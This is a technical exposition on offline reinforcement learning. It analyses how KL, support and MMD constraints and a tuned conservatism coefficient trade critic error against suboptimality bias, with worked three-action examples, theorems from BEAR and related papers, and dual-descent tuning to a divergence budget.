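For a single policy update, Dong and colleagues prove a lemma that relates the critic's error to the change in the policy. Fix a state and suppose the learned critic Q̃ differs from the true Q by at most e for every action. Tilting the same behaviour policy with each critic gives the intended policy π_Q and the actual policy π_Q̃. With β = 1/α,

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_Q\,\|\,\pi_{\tilde Q}) \le 2\beta e, \qquad \mathrm{TV}(\pi_Q,\pi_{\tilde Q}) \le \tfrac12\big(e^{2\beta e}-1\big)$$

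In the exponential, the base is Euler's number, and the e in the exponent is the critic's error. TV is the *total variation distance*, the largest difference between the probabilities that the two policies assign to the same set of actions. It lies between 0 and 1.

The proof compares the policies' probabilities for one action:

$$\frac{\pi_Q(a)}{\pi_{\tilde Q}(a)} = \exp\big(\beta(Q(a)-\tilde Q(a))\big)\cdot\frac{Z_{\tilde Q}}{Z_Q}$$

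Both factors lie between exp(−βe) and exp(βe), the second because each Z is an average of exponentials that differ by at most a factor of exp(βe). The ratio is therefore at most exp(2βe), so the KL divergence, which averages the ratio's logarithm, is at most 2βe. Adding up the largest possible differences and halving the result gives the bound on total variation.

These are upper bounds, and they can be very loose. In the three-action example, the critic is right about A and B and overrates C by 4, so e = 4. The table compares the bounds with the exact distances between the intended and actual policies:

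| α | KL divergence | Bound on KL | Total variation | Bound on total variation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.0008 | 0.8 | 0.004 | 0.61 |
| 1 | 0.11 | 8 | 0.12 | 1,490 |
| 0.5 | 0.88 | 16 | 0.59 | 4.4 million |

Total variation cannot exceed 1, so the bound on it is uninformative once βe is greater than about 0.55, or equivalently once α is less than about 1.8 times the error e. With e = 0.1 and α = 1, the bound guarantees that at most 11% of the probability moves. Reducing α to 0.1 raises the bound to 3.2, which is above the maximum possible value.

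Dong and colleagues call the effect exponential amplification, although the bound is exponential and the change in the policy is not. An error of at most e can multiply the odds of any set of actions by at most exp(2βe). This can change their probability by at most tanh(βe/2), which is close to βe/2 for small errors and levels off at 1. At βe = 1 it is 0.46. The lemma does show that the policy's exposure depends on the critic's error relative to α, so halving α has the same effect as doubling the error.

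The paper concludes from the lemma that no fixed coefficient can both exploit a reliable critic and protect against an unreliable one. The lemma cannot prove this, because an upper bound on the damage does not show that any damage occurs. In the three-action example, a fixed α of 1.34 works well. The practical difficulty is that e is unknown, differs between states, and changes during training. The lemma also takes the error as given, but a small α can increase it through the backup.

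### Collapse at a fixed temperature

Dong and colleagues also tested what happens over a full training run. They used QAM (Q-learning with Adjoint Matching) to train a flow policy, which turns random noise into an action through a sequence of learned steps. Ideally, QAM produces the tilted policy at a fixed β. They trained on tasks from Robomimic, a set of simulated robot-arm tasks with demonstrations by six human operators of mixed skill.

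On a can-moving task, QAM reached a success rate above 80% and then fell to near zero. Its training loss rose above 10²⁰ despite gradient clipping. The researchers tried six values of β from 0.01 to 3 (α from 100 down to about 0.33), with eight runs each. Most settings collapsed on this task and on a simpler lifting task. On a third task, the loss grew more slowly. A variant that adjusts the penalty during training to keep the divergence at a chosen value remained stable on all three tasks.

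The collapse shows that a fixed coefficient can fail even after a fairly wide search, but it doesn't confirm the lemma. The lemma concerns the ideal tilted policy, which changes by a limited amount, and a loss of 10²⁰ suggests that training had stopped tracking that policy. QAM passes the critic's gradient back through every step that generates an action, so numerical instability may have contributed as much as the critic's errors.

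A more direct test, on ten OGBench tasks, combined estimates from two critics instead of ten, which should make the estimates less accurate. QAM's average success rate fell from 37% to 30%, and its adaptive variant's from 73% to 69%. Both drops are in the predicted direction but small compared with the variation between runs, which had a standard deviation of 37 points on one task.

A fixed coefficient also gives little indication of how far the policy will move. On three two-dimensional test problems, QAM with β = 10 produced final KL divergences of 3.33, 1.46 and 1.34. With β = 1, none exceeded 0.25.

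### When the divergence is small and the estimates still diverge

Zhang and colleagues argue that keeping the KL divergence small is not enough to prevent the problems caused by straying from the data, because KL divergence depends only on action probabilities and not on the critic's values. Suppose an action has probability 0.01 in the data and the policy raises it to 0.02, reducing the other actions' probabilities proportionally. The divergence is only 0.004. But if the critic rates that action at 1,000 and all the others near 0, the policy's estimated value rises by about 10, and the backup passes that increase to earlier states.

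Pinsker's inequality expresses the general relation. For any function f of the action,

$$\big|\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[f]-\mathbb{E}_{\pi_b}[f]\big| \le (\max f-\min f)\sqrt{D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\|\pi_b)/2}$$

If the KL divergence between the learned policy and the policy that generated the data is 0.02, the square root of half the divergence is 0.1, so the critic's average values under the two policies can differ by up to a tenth of the critic's range. A small divergence therefore keeps these averages close only if the critic's range is limited.

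Zhang and colleagues apply the inequality to ΔQ, the change in the critic from one round to the next. They assume that each policy update finds some improvement according to the current critic, and that the average of ΔQ over the behaviour policy's actions is larger than the greatest absolute value of ΔQ times the square root above. The second assumption implies that ΔQ also has a positive average under the new policy. The policy update and the critic update therefore both raise the estimated value of the current policy in every round. The paper's threshold can be too small by a factor of two, because it uses the greatest absolute value of ΔQ where the inequality requires the range, which is up to twice as large if ΔQ takes both signs. The argument still works with the larger threshold.

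The theorem is weaker than the paper's claim that the estimates can diverge, because a quantity can increase in every round and still approach a limit. The theorem also relies on an assumption about ΔQ that describes how the network happens to generalise, which the paper argues for but does not prove. The experiments are stronger evidence. With a limit on the divergence, the critic's estimates diverged on three of six D4RL datasets. The BEAR paper had reported a similar result for a KL constraint on data from half-trained controllers. The constraint worked well on HalfCheetah, but the estimates tended to diverge on Hopper and Walker2d. Extensive hand-tuning of the penalty weight removed that instability, so at least some of these failures came from a badly set weight and not from KL divergence as such.

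The remedy in BRAC+ is to penalise the slope of the critic. Its training loss gains the term

$$\eta\;\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi}\Big[\big\|\nabla_a Q(s,a)\big\|\Big]\, f\big(D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\|\pi_b)\big)$$

where η is a weight that the program adjusts during training and f is a positive function that increases with the divergence. The further the policy is from the data, the flatter the critic has to be around the policy's actions. A flat critic gives the policy update little reason to move further out. (Other methods lower the estimates for unseen actions directly.)

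Without the slope penalty, performance on most of the six datasets began to fall after some training. Adding the penalty improved results in every case but one, which used Hopper data recorded while a controller was learning and maximum mean discrepancy in place of KL. Zhang and colleagues think the penalty suppressed some correct generalisation there. Each setting had only three runs. The penalty did not determine how strong the constraint should be, so the researchers still set a KL limit for each dataset, measured from the lowest divergence the policy could reach. For data from half-trained controllers, those limits ranged from 0.2 on Hopper to 7.0 on HalfCheetah.

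## What a strong constraint costs

In the three-action example, always choosing B earns 2. Even with an accurate critic, the penalised policy would earn only 1.53 at α = 1 and 1.40 at α = 2. The penalty alone causes this loss, because B makes up 29% of the data and the added penalty for always choosing it outweighs the extra reward. Kumar and colleagues, in their analysis of BEAR, call such a loss *suboptimality bias*. With α fixed, neither more data nor a better critic removes it.

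For a KL penalty in a single state, the bias has a simple ceiling. Suppose the critic is exact and the best action has value Q* and probability p in the data. Always choosing that action scores Q* − α log(1/p) on the penalised objective. The tilted policy has the highest possible score, and its expected value is at least as high as its score, so

$$Q^* - \mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi_\alpha}[Q(a)] \le \alpha\log\frac{1}{p}$$

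The loss for action B is at most 1.24α, and at α = 1 it is 0.47. For an action that makes up 1% of the data, the loss is at most 4.61α.

A fixed limit on the divergence can exclude the best policy. *Adversarial Fine-Tuning in Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning for Robust Robot Control* (Ayabe, Kera and Kawamoto, 2025) studies simulated legged robots whose motors develop faults. Suppose a fault removes 30% of a joint's torque. If the recorded commands average 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.1, the policy must command about 0.71 to get the same movement. If its standard deviation is also 0.1, its KL divergence from the recorded commands is 2.3, so a limit of 1 would rule it out.

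Ayabe and colleagues give a lemma that if compensating for a fault requires actions beyond the limit, a method that enforces the limit cannot generally learn to compensate. This conclusion nearly restates the assumption. The data also contain no faulty robots, so even an offline method without any limit would have no evidence about faults. They therefore remove the penalty after offline training and let the robot practise with simulated faults.

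### Bias and error in one bound

The BEAR paper puts the cost of a strong constraint and the cost of a weak one into a single inequality. Let Π be the set of policies that the constraint permits. The restricted backup computes its targets with the best policy in Π, instead of the best action of all. Repeating it gives a policy π_k after round k, whose expected loss in the long run satisfies

$$\mathbb{E}_{s\sim\rho_0}\big[|V^{\pi_k}(s)-V^*(s)|\big] \;\le\; \frac{2\gamma}{(1-\gamma)^2}\,C(\Pi)\,\mathbb{E}_{s\sim D}\Big[\max_{\pi\in\Pi}\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi}[\delta(s,a)]\Big] \;+\; \frac{b(\Pi)}{1-\gamma}$$

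This is Theorem 4.1, with a factor of 2 that appears in the proof but not in the published statement. V* is the value under the best possible policy, and ρ₀ is the distribution of starting states. The paper writes b(Π) as α(Π), which is unrelated to the conservatism coefficient.

The *concentrability coefficient* C(Π) measures how far the permitted policies can carry the system from the recorded states. For each number of steps k, let c(k) be the largest factor by which any sequence of permitted policies can raise the probability of a state above its share of the data. Then

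$$C(\Pi) = (1-\gamma)^2\sum_{k\ge1} k\,\gamma^{k-1}c(k)$$

C(Π) is a weighted average of the c(k), and at γ = 0.99 the weighted mean of k is 199 steps. If a state makes up 0.1% of the data and a permitted policy has a 50% chance of being in it after k steps, c(k) is at least 500. If a permitted policy can reach a state that the data lack, C(Π) is infinite. Its smallest possible value is 1, which it reaches only if the behaviour policy is the sole policy in Π and the mix of states stays the same over time.

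The first term of the bound multiplies C(Π) by the fitting error δ, measured in each state under the worst permitted policy. Widening Π therefore raises this term in two ways, by letting policies reach less familiar states and by letting them choose actions on which the critic fits its targets badly.

The second term is the suboptimality bias. The quantity b(Π) is the largest difference between one backup of the true optimal values with free choice of action and another with a policy from Π. If Π contains only the behaviour policy, the three-action state yields 1.28 instead of 2, a shortfall of 0.72. Repeated at every step, that adds up to 72 at γ = 0.99. Widening Π never increases b(Π), which reaches zero once Π contains an optimal policy.

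Kumar and colleagues illustrate the trade-off on a small grid. The task is to go from the top left corner to the bottom left, but the recorded behaviour heads for the bottom right, with a little random exploration. An unrestricted backup spreads large errors from rarely visited squares into well-covered ones. Restricting the backup to the behaviour policy stops most of the spread, but the critic learns the values of a policy that goes to the wrong corner. An intermediate restriction keeps the errors in the poorly covered region and adds little bias.

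The inequality shows the direction of each effect but is too loose for choosing a constraint. At γ = 0.99, the factor in front of the error term is 19,800. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, no policy can lose more than 100, and an average fitting error of about 0.005 is enough to raise the bound to 100. Computing b(Π) would also require the optimal values, which training is meant to find.

### Matching probabilities or only the support

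How much bias a constraint adds for a given amount of protection depends on the shape of Π. Suppose the recorded behaviour picks uniformly at random among ten actions, one worth 1 and the others 0. Each action has a tenth of the data, so with a large dataset the critic can learn all ten values well. A policy that always chooses the best action has a KL divergence of log 10, or 2.30, from the recorded behaviour. A KL limit of 0.2 would hold the probability of the best action to 0.33, and a penalty with α = 1 would hold it to 0.23. Kumar and colleagues use near-uniform behaviour to argue against constraints on probabilities, because the policy has to act almost at random even though the data are good enough to learn from.

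A proposed alternative is a *support constraint*, which forbids any action whose probability under the behavior policy π_b is below a threshold p₀ and leaves the policy free to choose among the rest. If π_b takes ten actions equally often and p₀ is 0.05, all ten are allowed, and the policy may always take the best one.

In the three-action example, where the critic overrates C, the result depends entirely on the threshold:

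| Threshold p₀ | Permitted actions | Policy's choice | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| up to 0.01 | A, B, C | C | 0 |
| above 0.01, up to 0.29 | A, B | B | 2 |
| above 0.29, up to 0.70 | A | A | 1 |

The support constraint in the middle row earns more than any KL penalty, the best of which earned 1.37. A KL limit must be at least 1.24 to allow a policy that always chooses B. But at that limit, the policy with the highest estimated value chooses C 37% of the time and actually earns 1.06, less than copying the data. The support constraint does better because it can exclude C without restricting B. If C had made up 30% of the data, no threshold could have excluded it while still allowing B.

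Theorem 4.2 bounds the concentrability coefficient for a support constraint:

$$C(\Pi_{p_0}) \le C(\pi_b)\left(1+\frac{\gamma\,(1-p_0)}{(1-\gamma)\,f(p_0)}\right)$$

f(p₀) is the smallest share of the data from any state that the permitted policies can reach. Raising the threshold lowers the bound because it removes actions and may make rare states unreachable. The proof shows that a permitted policy's action probabilities differ from π_b's by at most 1 − p₀ in total variation, then bounds how far this can shift the state distribution, and divides by f(p₀).

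The theorem guarantees a finite coefficient, but not a small one. With γ = 0.99, p₀ = 0.1 and f = 0.001, the bound is at least 89,101. A simpler argument gives a tighter bound. No state can have a probability above 1, so c(k) is at most 1/f, and C(Π) is at most 1,000.

The size of f matters because rare actions can follow one another. A support constraint with a threshold of 0.1 permits an action of probability 0.1 at every step. Ten such actions in a row have a probability of one in ten billion under the behaviour policy, so a dataset of a million steps almost certainly doesn't contain the sequence and may not contain the state it leads to. A KL penalty adds 2.3α for each of those actions, or 23α in total, whereas the support constraint adds no penalty.

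The argument for support constraints also assumes that the critic is about as accurate for rare actions in the data as for common ones. Kumar and colleagues justify this by the flexibility of neural networks, but a flexible network doesn't remove noise in the rewards. In a state with 20 rows, an action with probability 0.05 appears about once, so the policy may commit to it because of a single outcome. Kumar and colleagues tried weighting each row by 1/π_b(a|s), which gives rare actions as much total weight as common ones in the critic's loss, but found little benefit.

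BEAR enforces the support constraint only approximately, by keeping the maximum mean discrepancy between the policy and a model of the behaviour policy below a threshold of 0.05. With unlimited samples, this measure would force the two distributions to match exactly. With fewer than about ten, it barely distinguishes a bell curve from a uniform distribution over the same range, so it mostly detects actions outside that range. Four or five samples worked slightly better than ten, which fits this explanation.

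On data from half-trained Hopper and Walker2d controllers, BEAR with this constraint outperformed BEAR with a KL constraint, even after the KL version was hand-tuned to stop its estimates from diverging. The KL version did well on expert data and sometimes learned faster on HalfCheetah. BCQ, an earlier method that keeps the policy close to the recorded action probabilities, often scored about the same as behaviour cloning and did poorly on random data, where BEAR improved on the recorded behaviour. These results favour the looser constraint, but Wu and colleagues later found no such disadvantage for KL when they tuned each divergence separately. Part of the difference may therefore come from the rest of the algorithm.

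### How the best penalty varies across datasets

Liu, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *SelfBC*, measured the effect of the penalty by training TD3+BC with nine penalty weights on 12 D4RL datasets. There were four datasets for each of three simulated robots, HalfCheetah, Hopper and Walker2d. The data came from a half-trained controller ("medium"), from the training of such a controller ("medium-replay"), from an expert, or from a mixture of half-trained and expert controllers ("medium-expert"). The weights ranged from the default down to 0.5% of it, or from 0.4 to 0.002 times the average size of Q in the notation used here.

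As the penalty weakened, the final policy's mean squared distance from the recorded actions grew steadily, while its score rose and then fell. The default penalty was therefore often too strong, but weakening it far enough made the policy collapse.

How far the penalty could fall depended on the data. On their plots of score against distance, Liu and colleagues omitted the lightest penalties to keep the scale readable. The table shows the lightest penalty that remained, and the one they later chose for their own method, both as multiples of the average size of Q:

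| Data | Lightest penalty on the plots | Penalty in their own method |
|---|---|---|
| Medium and medium-replay, all robots | 0.004 | 0.4 |
| Medium-expert and expert, Walker2d | 0.02 | 1.0 |
| Medium-expert and expert, HalfCheetah and Hopper | 0.04 | 1.0 |

The second column roughly shows the penalty at which training broke down, and the best penalty is somewhere above it. With expert data, the results went off the scale at a penalty five to ten times heavier than with medium data. The researchers also chose a penalty 2.5 times heavier for the datasets with expert behaviour, though without careful tuning. Both differences make sense, because expert data cover a narrow range of actions, so leaving that range is riskier, and there is less to gain from leaving it.

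On the six medium and medium-replay datasets, TD3+BC's published average score is 63.1. Liu and colleagues' method, which penalises distance from a slowly updated copy of the learned policy, averaged 83.2. When they trained TD3+BC for twice as long, it averaged 64.6, so too little training does not explain most of the gap. On the six datasets with expert behaviour, TD3+BC averaged 102.3 and the new method 105.1. The methods differ in more than the strength of the constraint, but the results suggest that a fixed pull towards the data lowers scores much more when the data are mediocre.

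### Why the coefficient should shrink as data grow

KL divergence depends on the proportions of actions in the data, not on their counts. An action that makes up 1% of the data gets the same penalty whether it appears in one row or 10,000, although the critic's estimate of its value is far more reliable in the second case. A coefficient that suits a small dataset will therefore be too large for a big one of the same kind.

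A problem with two actions and an exact critic makes the cost precise. Let the actions be equally common in the data, with values 1 and 1 − α, for some α up to 1. The gap between them is α, so the tilt multiplies the odds of the better action by exp(α/α), about 2.72. The policy still picks the worse action with probability 0.27 and loses 0.27α. If α is greater than 1, give the worse action a value of 0. The tilt is then weaker and the loss is at least 0.27. In both cases

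$$\text{loss} \;\ge\; 0.27\,\min(1,\alpha)$$

In *Optimal Conservative Offline RL with General Function Approximation via Augmented Lagrangian* (2022), Rashidinejad, Zhu and colleagues prove a lower bound of the same order for a two-armed bandit, which has one state and two actions. The bound applies to an existing method, based on an algorithm by Zhan and others, that learns the ratio between the learned and recorded probabilities of each action and penalises a function of that ratio. The proof requires the function to have a bounded slope, so it doesn't cover KL divergence, whose slope is infinite at zero, but the calculation above shows that KL has the same problem.

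The bound describes the worst case, where the gap between the actions is chosen for each α to make the loss large. The loss can be much smaller if the gap is fixed. With a gap of 0.2, it is 0.024 at α = 0.1 and about 0.00001 at α = 0.02. But a user who doesn't know the gaps can't rule out one close to α, and more data would not reduce the loss in that case.

The critic's statistical error typically falls in proportion to 1/√N, where N is the number of rows. Going from 10,000 rows to a million cuts this error to a tenth, but a fixed penalty coefficient α can leave the same loss as before. For the loss to shrink as quickly as the error, α has to fall at least as fast as 1/√N. For bandits, Rashidinejad and colleagues prove that setting α in proportion to 1/√N, which halves it when the data quadruple, achieves a loss of order 1/√N, provided the data cover both the best policy and the best penalised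 policy.

They also show that this existing method can fail when it has no penalty. In their example, the better action is worth 1/2 and the worse action 1/3, and the dataset contains only two rows of the worse action on average, however large N is. If the recorded rewards for the worse action all happen to be 1, the method chooses that action and loses 1/6. The proof guarantees only about a 1 in 600 chance of this, but that chance doesn't fall as N grows.

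The cause is particular to the method. The learned ratios should describe probabilities that add up to 1, but the unpenalised version doesn't enforce this strongly enough. Rashidinejad and colleagues' own method replaces the penalty on the ratios with one on totals other than 1, which solves the problem without any pull towards the data. With more than one state, the pull in the existing method is insufficient, because for every α there is a problem on which the loss shrinks more slowly than 1/√N. An α small enough to avoid the bias is too small to keep the ratios valid in rare states. This part of the result has little bearing on methods such as TD3+BC, whose policies always produce valid actions, but the bias from a large α applies to them too.

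### A faster rate for a different objective

A result from October 2026 seems at first to point the other way. Hao, Jiang and Qiu (2026), in *Fast Rates for Offline Q-Learning with KL Regularization*, prove that with a fixed KL penalty, the loss can fall in proportion to 1/K, where K is the number of recorded episodes. Halving the loss then takes twice as much data, instead of the usual four times. For problems with S states, A actions, H steps per episode and rewards between 0 and 1, their stronger bound is, up to a constant and logarithmic factors,

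$$\text{loss on the penalised objective} \;\lesssim\; \frac{H^6\,S\,A\,C_\alpha}{\alpha K}$$

C_α is the largest ratio between how often the best penalised policy takes an action in a state at a given step and how often that happens in the data. The paper's η is 1/α.

Under the penalised objective, the best policy is the tilted policy rather than the one with the highest reward, so the bias from the two-action problem doesn't count as a loss. If α is very large, copying the reference policy is nearly optimal, so a program can achieve a tiny loss without using the data. Hao and colleagues make this point and note that their result does not contradict the slower lower bound for ordinary rewards.

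The faster rate can be derived for a single state. Suppose the critic's error is at most e for every action. A policy's shortfall on the penalised objective is α times its KL divergence from the correct tilted policy. For a policy tilted with the wrong critic, that divergence is at most e²/(2α²), so the shortfall is at most e²/(2α). Since e typically falls as 1/√N, this bound falls as 1/N.

For the loss in actual reward, add the ceiling on the bias from the start of this section:

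$$\text{loss in reward} \;\le\; \alpha\log\frac{1}{p} + \frac{e^2}{2\alpha}$$

The first term is smaller when α is small, and the second is smaller when α is large. Their sum is smallest at α = e/√(2 log(1/p)), where it equals e√(2 log(1/p)). By this bound, the best α is proportional to the critic's error and shrinks as 1/√N. The loss shrinks at the same rate, rather than the faster one, because α has to decrease as the dataset grows.

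This calculation assumes the same limit on the error for common and rare actions. Under that assumption a constraint is hardly needed, because always choosing the action with the highest estimate would lose at most 2e. Real critics tend to be less accurate on rare actions. To protect against this, Hao and colleagues' stronger bound relies on a separate deduction from each training target. Unlike the KL penalty, this deduction shrinks as the number of examples of the action in that state grows.

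Without the deduction, the 1/K rate still holds, but the bound gains a factor of exp(H(H+1)/α). For ten-step episodes (H = 10) and α = 1, that factor is about 10⁴⁸. Raising α to 110 reduces it to 2.7. But an episode's total reward is at most 10, so at α = 110 the best penalised policy can change the reference policy's odds between two actions by at most about 10%.

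## Tuning the coefficient to a target divergence

The right coefficient depends on the scale of the rewards, the accuracy of the critic and the size of the dataset, so a value that works well on one task can work badly on another. Instead of setting the coefficient, a user can choose how far the policy may move from the data, and a program can adjust the coefficient during training to hold the policy at that distance. This distance is called the *target divergence*, or budget, and is written ε.

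### From a penalty to a constraint

The policy update now solves a constrained problem:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{s\sim D,\,a\sim\pi}\big[Q(s,a)\big] \quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}_{s\sim D}\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_b)\big]\le\varepsilon$$

The standard way to handle such a constraint is to move it into the objective with a multiplier α ≥ 0, which gives the Lagrangian:

$$\mathcal{L}(\pi,\alpha) = \mathbb{E}_{s\sim D}\Big[\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi}[Q(s,a)] - \alpha\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_b)\Big] + \alpha\varepsilon$$

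The last term doesn't depend on the policy, so for a given α, maximising the Lagrangian over policies is the same as maximising the penalised objective, and the solution is again the tilted policy. The conservatism coefficient α is the Lagrange multiplier of the divergence constraint.

To find the right α, let g(α) be the largest value of the Lagrangian over all policies. In a single state, g(α) = α log Z + αε, and its derivative is

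$$g'(\alpha) = \varepsilon - D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_\alpha\,\|\,\pi_b)$$

The correct multiplier minimises g. If the tilted policy is over budget, the derivative is negative and α should rise. If it is under budget, α should fall. A small step in the right direction gives the update

$$\alpha \leftarrow \max\big(0,\;\alpha+\eta\,(\hat D-\varepsilon)\big)$$

where D̂ is the measured divergence and η is a step size. This is *dual descent*. The maximum with zero matters because a negative α would reward the policy for leaving the data. Dong and colleagues use this rule for flow policies, as does *Q-Learning with Scalar Adjoint Matching* (2026).

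α is the rate at which the policy's estimated reward rises as the divergence budget increases. In the three-action example, α is about 1.5, so raising the budget from 0.10 to 0.11 would raise the estimated reward by about 0.015.

Many programs adjust the logarithm of α instead:

$$\log\alpha \leftarrow \log\alpha+\eta\,(\hat D-\varepsilon)$$

The logarithmic update multiplies α by exp(η(D̂ − ε)), so α stays positive and changes in proportion to its size. The same η then works for small and large rewards. Close to the target in the three-action example, each logarithmic update removes a fraction of about 0.25η of the remaining gap in divergence, whatever the reward scale. Each additive update removes 0.17η of the gap at the original reward scale and 0.017η if all rewards are ten times larger.

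### The training loop

Before training starts, the program fits a model of the behaviour policy to the recorded actions, usually by maximum likelihood. It then repeats these steps:

1. Draw a batch of rows from the dataset.
2. Update the critic, using next actions from the current policy.
3. Update the policy to increase the critic's estimate minus α times the divergence, with α held constant.
4. Draw actions from the updated policy in the batch's states, and average log π − log π_b to estimate the divergence.
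5. Raise α if the estimate is above ε, and lower it otherwise.
6. Move the slow copy of the critic towards the current one.

Only steps 4 and 5 are new, and they add little computation because step 3 already uses the same log-probabilities. If the method also subtracts the penalty inside the critic's targets, every change in α also changes the values the critic is trained to predict.

### A budget in the three-action example

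Suppose the behaviour policy chooses actions A, B and C with probabilities 0.70, 0.29 and 0.01, and the critic estimates their values as 1, 2 and 4. A divergence budget of 0.10 gives α ≈ 1.5. The resulting policy chooses the overrated action C with probability 0.06 and has a true expected value of 1.37. Fixing α at 1.5 would give the same policy.

The two approaches differ once the rewards change. If all rewards are ten times larger, the critic's estimates become 10, 20 and 40, and a fixed α of 1.5 puts more than 99.99% of the probability on C. With a budget, the divergence of 4.60 is far over the limit, so α rises. The table follows the logarithmic update with a step size of 0.2, assuming that the policy reaches its optimum after each change in α:

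| Updates | α | KL divergence | Probability of C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.5 | 4.60 | above 0.9999 |
| 1 | 3.7 | 3.71 | 0.87 |
| 2 | 7.6 | 0.67 | 0.22 |
| 3 | 8.5 | 0.48 | 0.17 |
| 5 | 9.7 | 0.32 | 0.13 |
| in the limit | 15 | 0.10 | 0.06 |

At α = 15 the policy is the same as it was before the rewards changed.

This insensitivity to scale is a drawback when the estimates differ only because of noise. Suppose they were 0.001, 0.002 and 0.004. A fixed α of 1.5 would keep the policy almost identical to the behaviour policy. Dual descent would lower α to 0.0015 and move the policy just as far as before, because maximising Q under a budget uses the whole budget whenever the estimates differ between actions, whether or not moving is worthwhile.

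The right budget also depends on the critic's errors. With the original rewards, a budget of 2.21 would lead to α = 0.5, where the policy earns less than one that copies the data. Dual descent only finds the α that matches a given budget, so the budget has to be chosen separately.

### When the multiplier gives the exact answer

For a fixed critic and a policy that can take any probabilities, the multiplier solves the constrained problem exactly, so the lowest value of g equals the highest expected Q-value that any policy within the budget can achieve. This holds because the expected Q-value is linear in the policy's probabilities, the KL divergence is convex in them, and copying the data gives a divergence of zero, which is below any positive budget.

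*Optimality Inductive Biases and Agnostic Guidelines for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021) analyzes the case where the budget applies to the divergence averaged over states. The second derivative of the Lagrangian with respect to π(a|s) is −αρ(s)/π(a|s), where ρ(s) is the state's frequency in the data. This is never positive, so the solution is a maximum. Because ρ(s) multiplies both the value and the penalty, it cancels out of the solution, leaving one α for all states.

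The guarantee can fail if the policy has a restricted form. Suppose the policy in the three-action example must always take the same action. Its divergence can then only be 0.36 for A, 1.24 for B or 4.61 for C. A maximises the penalised objective when α is above 1.13, and B does when α is between 0.59 and 1.13. If the budget is 1.0, only A satisfies it. But while the policy takes A, the divergence is under budget, so α falls until the policy switches to B. The divergence is then over budget, so α rises until the policy switches back. If the budget is 0.10, all three actions exceed it, so α rises forever.

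Gaussian policies can have this problem too. Suppose one physician's doses cluster around 2 mg and the other's around 8 mg, each with a standard deviation of 0.5 mg, in the same 70:30 proportion. The closest single Gaussian matches the first physician's doses, and its KL divergence from the mixture is 0.36. No Gaussian policy could meet a budget of 0.10, so α would grow until the policy copied that physician, however high the critic's estimate for 8 mg. BRAC+ avoids unreachable targets by setting its limit relative to the lowest divergence the policy can reach.

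In practice the critic also changes at every step, and g changes with it. The guarantee holds only for a fixed critic, so the optimal α shifts during training. Neither duality theory nor the update rule ensures that the critic, policy and α converge together.

### Earlier uses of a divergence limit

The idea comes from ordinary reinforcement learning, where trust-region methods limit the KL divergence between each new policy and the previous one. Maximum a posteriori policy optimisation (MPO, 2018) reweights the previous policy by the exponentiated critic and sets the temperature from a KL limit. These methods limit the size of each update, but the policy can still move arbitrarily far from where it started over many updates. An offline budget is measured from a fixed reference, so it limits the total distance.

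One version of SAC, the algorithm that failed on expert data without a penalty, adjusts its entropy coefficient to hold a target *entropy*, a measure of how random the policy is. For a bounded set of actions, entropy is a constant minus the KL divergence from the uniform policy, so setting a minimum entropy also sets a maximum KL divergence from uniformly random behaviour. Wu and colleagues point out that their value-penalty method becomes SAC if the divergence is replaced by a one-sample estimate of the entropy term.

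A line search can match a divergence budget without dual descent. *Trust-PCL* (2017) uses episodes sampled with the previous policy to calculate the divergence that each candidate coefficient would produce, then picks the coefficient whose divergence is closest to the limit. The paper contrasts this with methods that adjust the coefficient in response to training progress. A line search responds immediately to a change in the critic, but it calculates the divergence of the ideal tilted policy, which may differ from the divergence of the network being trained. Dual descent uses the network's measured divergence.

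### BEAR's adaptive penalty

BEAR brought dual descent to offline learning in 2019, with maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) in place of KL. To calculate it in a state, the program draws n actions x from the learned policy and n actions y from a model of the behaviour policy:

$$\mathrm{MMD}^2 = \frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{i,j}k(x_i,x_j)-\frac{2}{n^2}\sum_{i,j}k(x_i,y_j)+\frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{i,j}k(y_i,y_j)$$

The kernel k measures how similar two actions are. Kumar and colleagues mostly used k(x,y) = exp(−‖x − y‖/σ) with σ = 10 or 20, which is 1 for identical actions and falls towards 0 as they move apart. If the two sets of actions are far apart, the middle term is small and the total is large. Computing the total requires only sampled actions, not their probability densities.

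The target was an average MMD of 0.05, and the multiplier's learning rate was 0.001. To prevent instability, the program kept log α between −5 and 10, so α could range from 0.007 to about 22,000.

The same paper contains evidence against applying this recipe to KL. The KL version of BEAR had to be tuned by hand on Hopper and Walker2d because plain dual descent was always unstable. Kumar and colleagues also tested KL-control, an existing method with a KL penalty, and tuned its temperature automatically as in SAC. On data from a half-trained policy, KL-control usually did no better than behaviour cloning, and sometimes did worse.

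### Fixed against adaptive weights

Wu and colleagues tested whether the adaptation helps by rebuilding BEAR inside their BRAC framework. They found that with the recommended threshold of 0.05, α kept rising throughout training because the policy was almost never within that limit. BEAR was in effect applying a large and growing penalty.

The way BEAR estimates MMD may explain this. Even if both sets of actions come from the same policy, the formula above gives an average MMD² of (2/n)(1 − κ), where κ is the average kernel value for two independent actions. With five samples from each policy, σ = 10 and six action dimensions, each with a standard deviation of 0.1, the average MMD² is about 0.013, which corresponds to an MMD of 0.11. A perfect copy of the behaviour policy would then appear to be more than twice the permitted distance away, and no increase in α could correct that. This bias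 depends on the spread of the actions, so it won't exceed the threshold in every state.

To compare the two approaches, the researchers used the same robots, datasets and learning rates as in their test of the value penalty. They had stopped training each controller when its return passed 4,000 for HalfCheetah, or 1,000 for Ant, Hopper and Walker2d. One of the five datasets for each robot contained only the controller's actions. In the other four, 40% of the steps came from the controller, 20% from random actions, and 40% from a noisy version of the controller. The noisy version either replaced 10% or 30% of the controller's actions with random ones, or added Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 or 0.3.

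Wu and colleagues tested fixed α values of 3, 10, 30, 100 and 300, and adaptive thresholds of 0.015, 0.05, 0.15, 0.5 and 1.5. For each version, they kept the settings with the best average over a robot's five datasets. Every result is an average over five runs. Both versions usually did much better than the half-trained controller, but the fixed version had "a consistent modest advantage", so they used fixed weights in the rest of their experiments.

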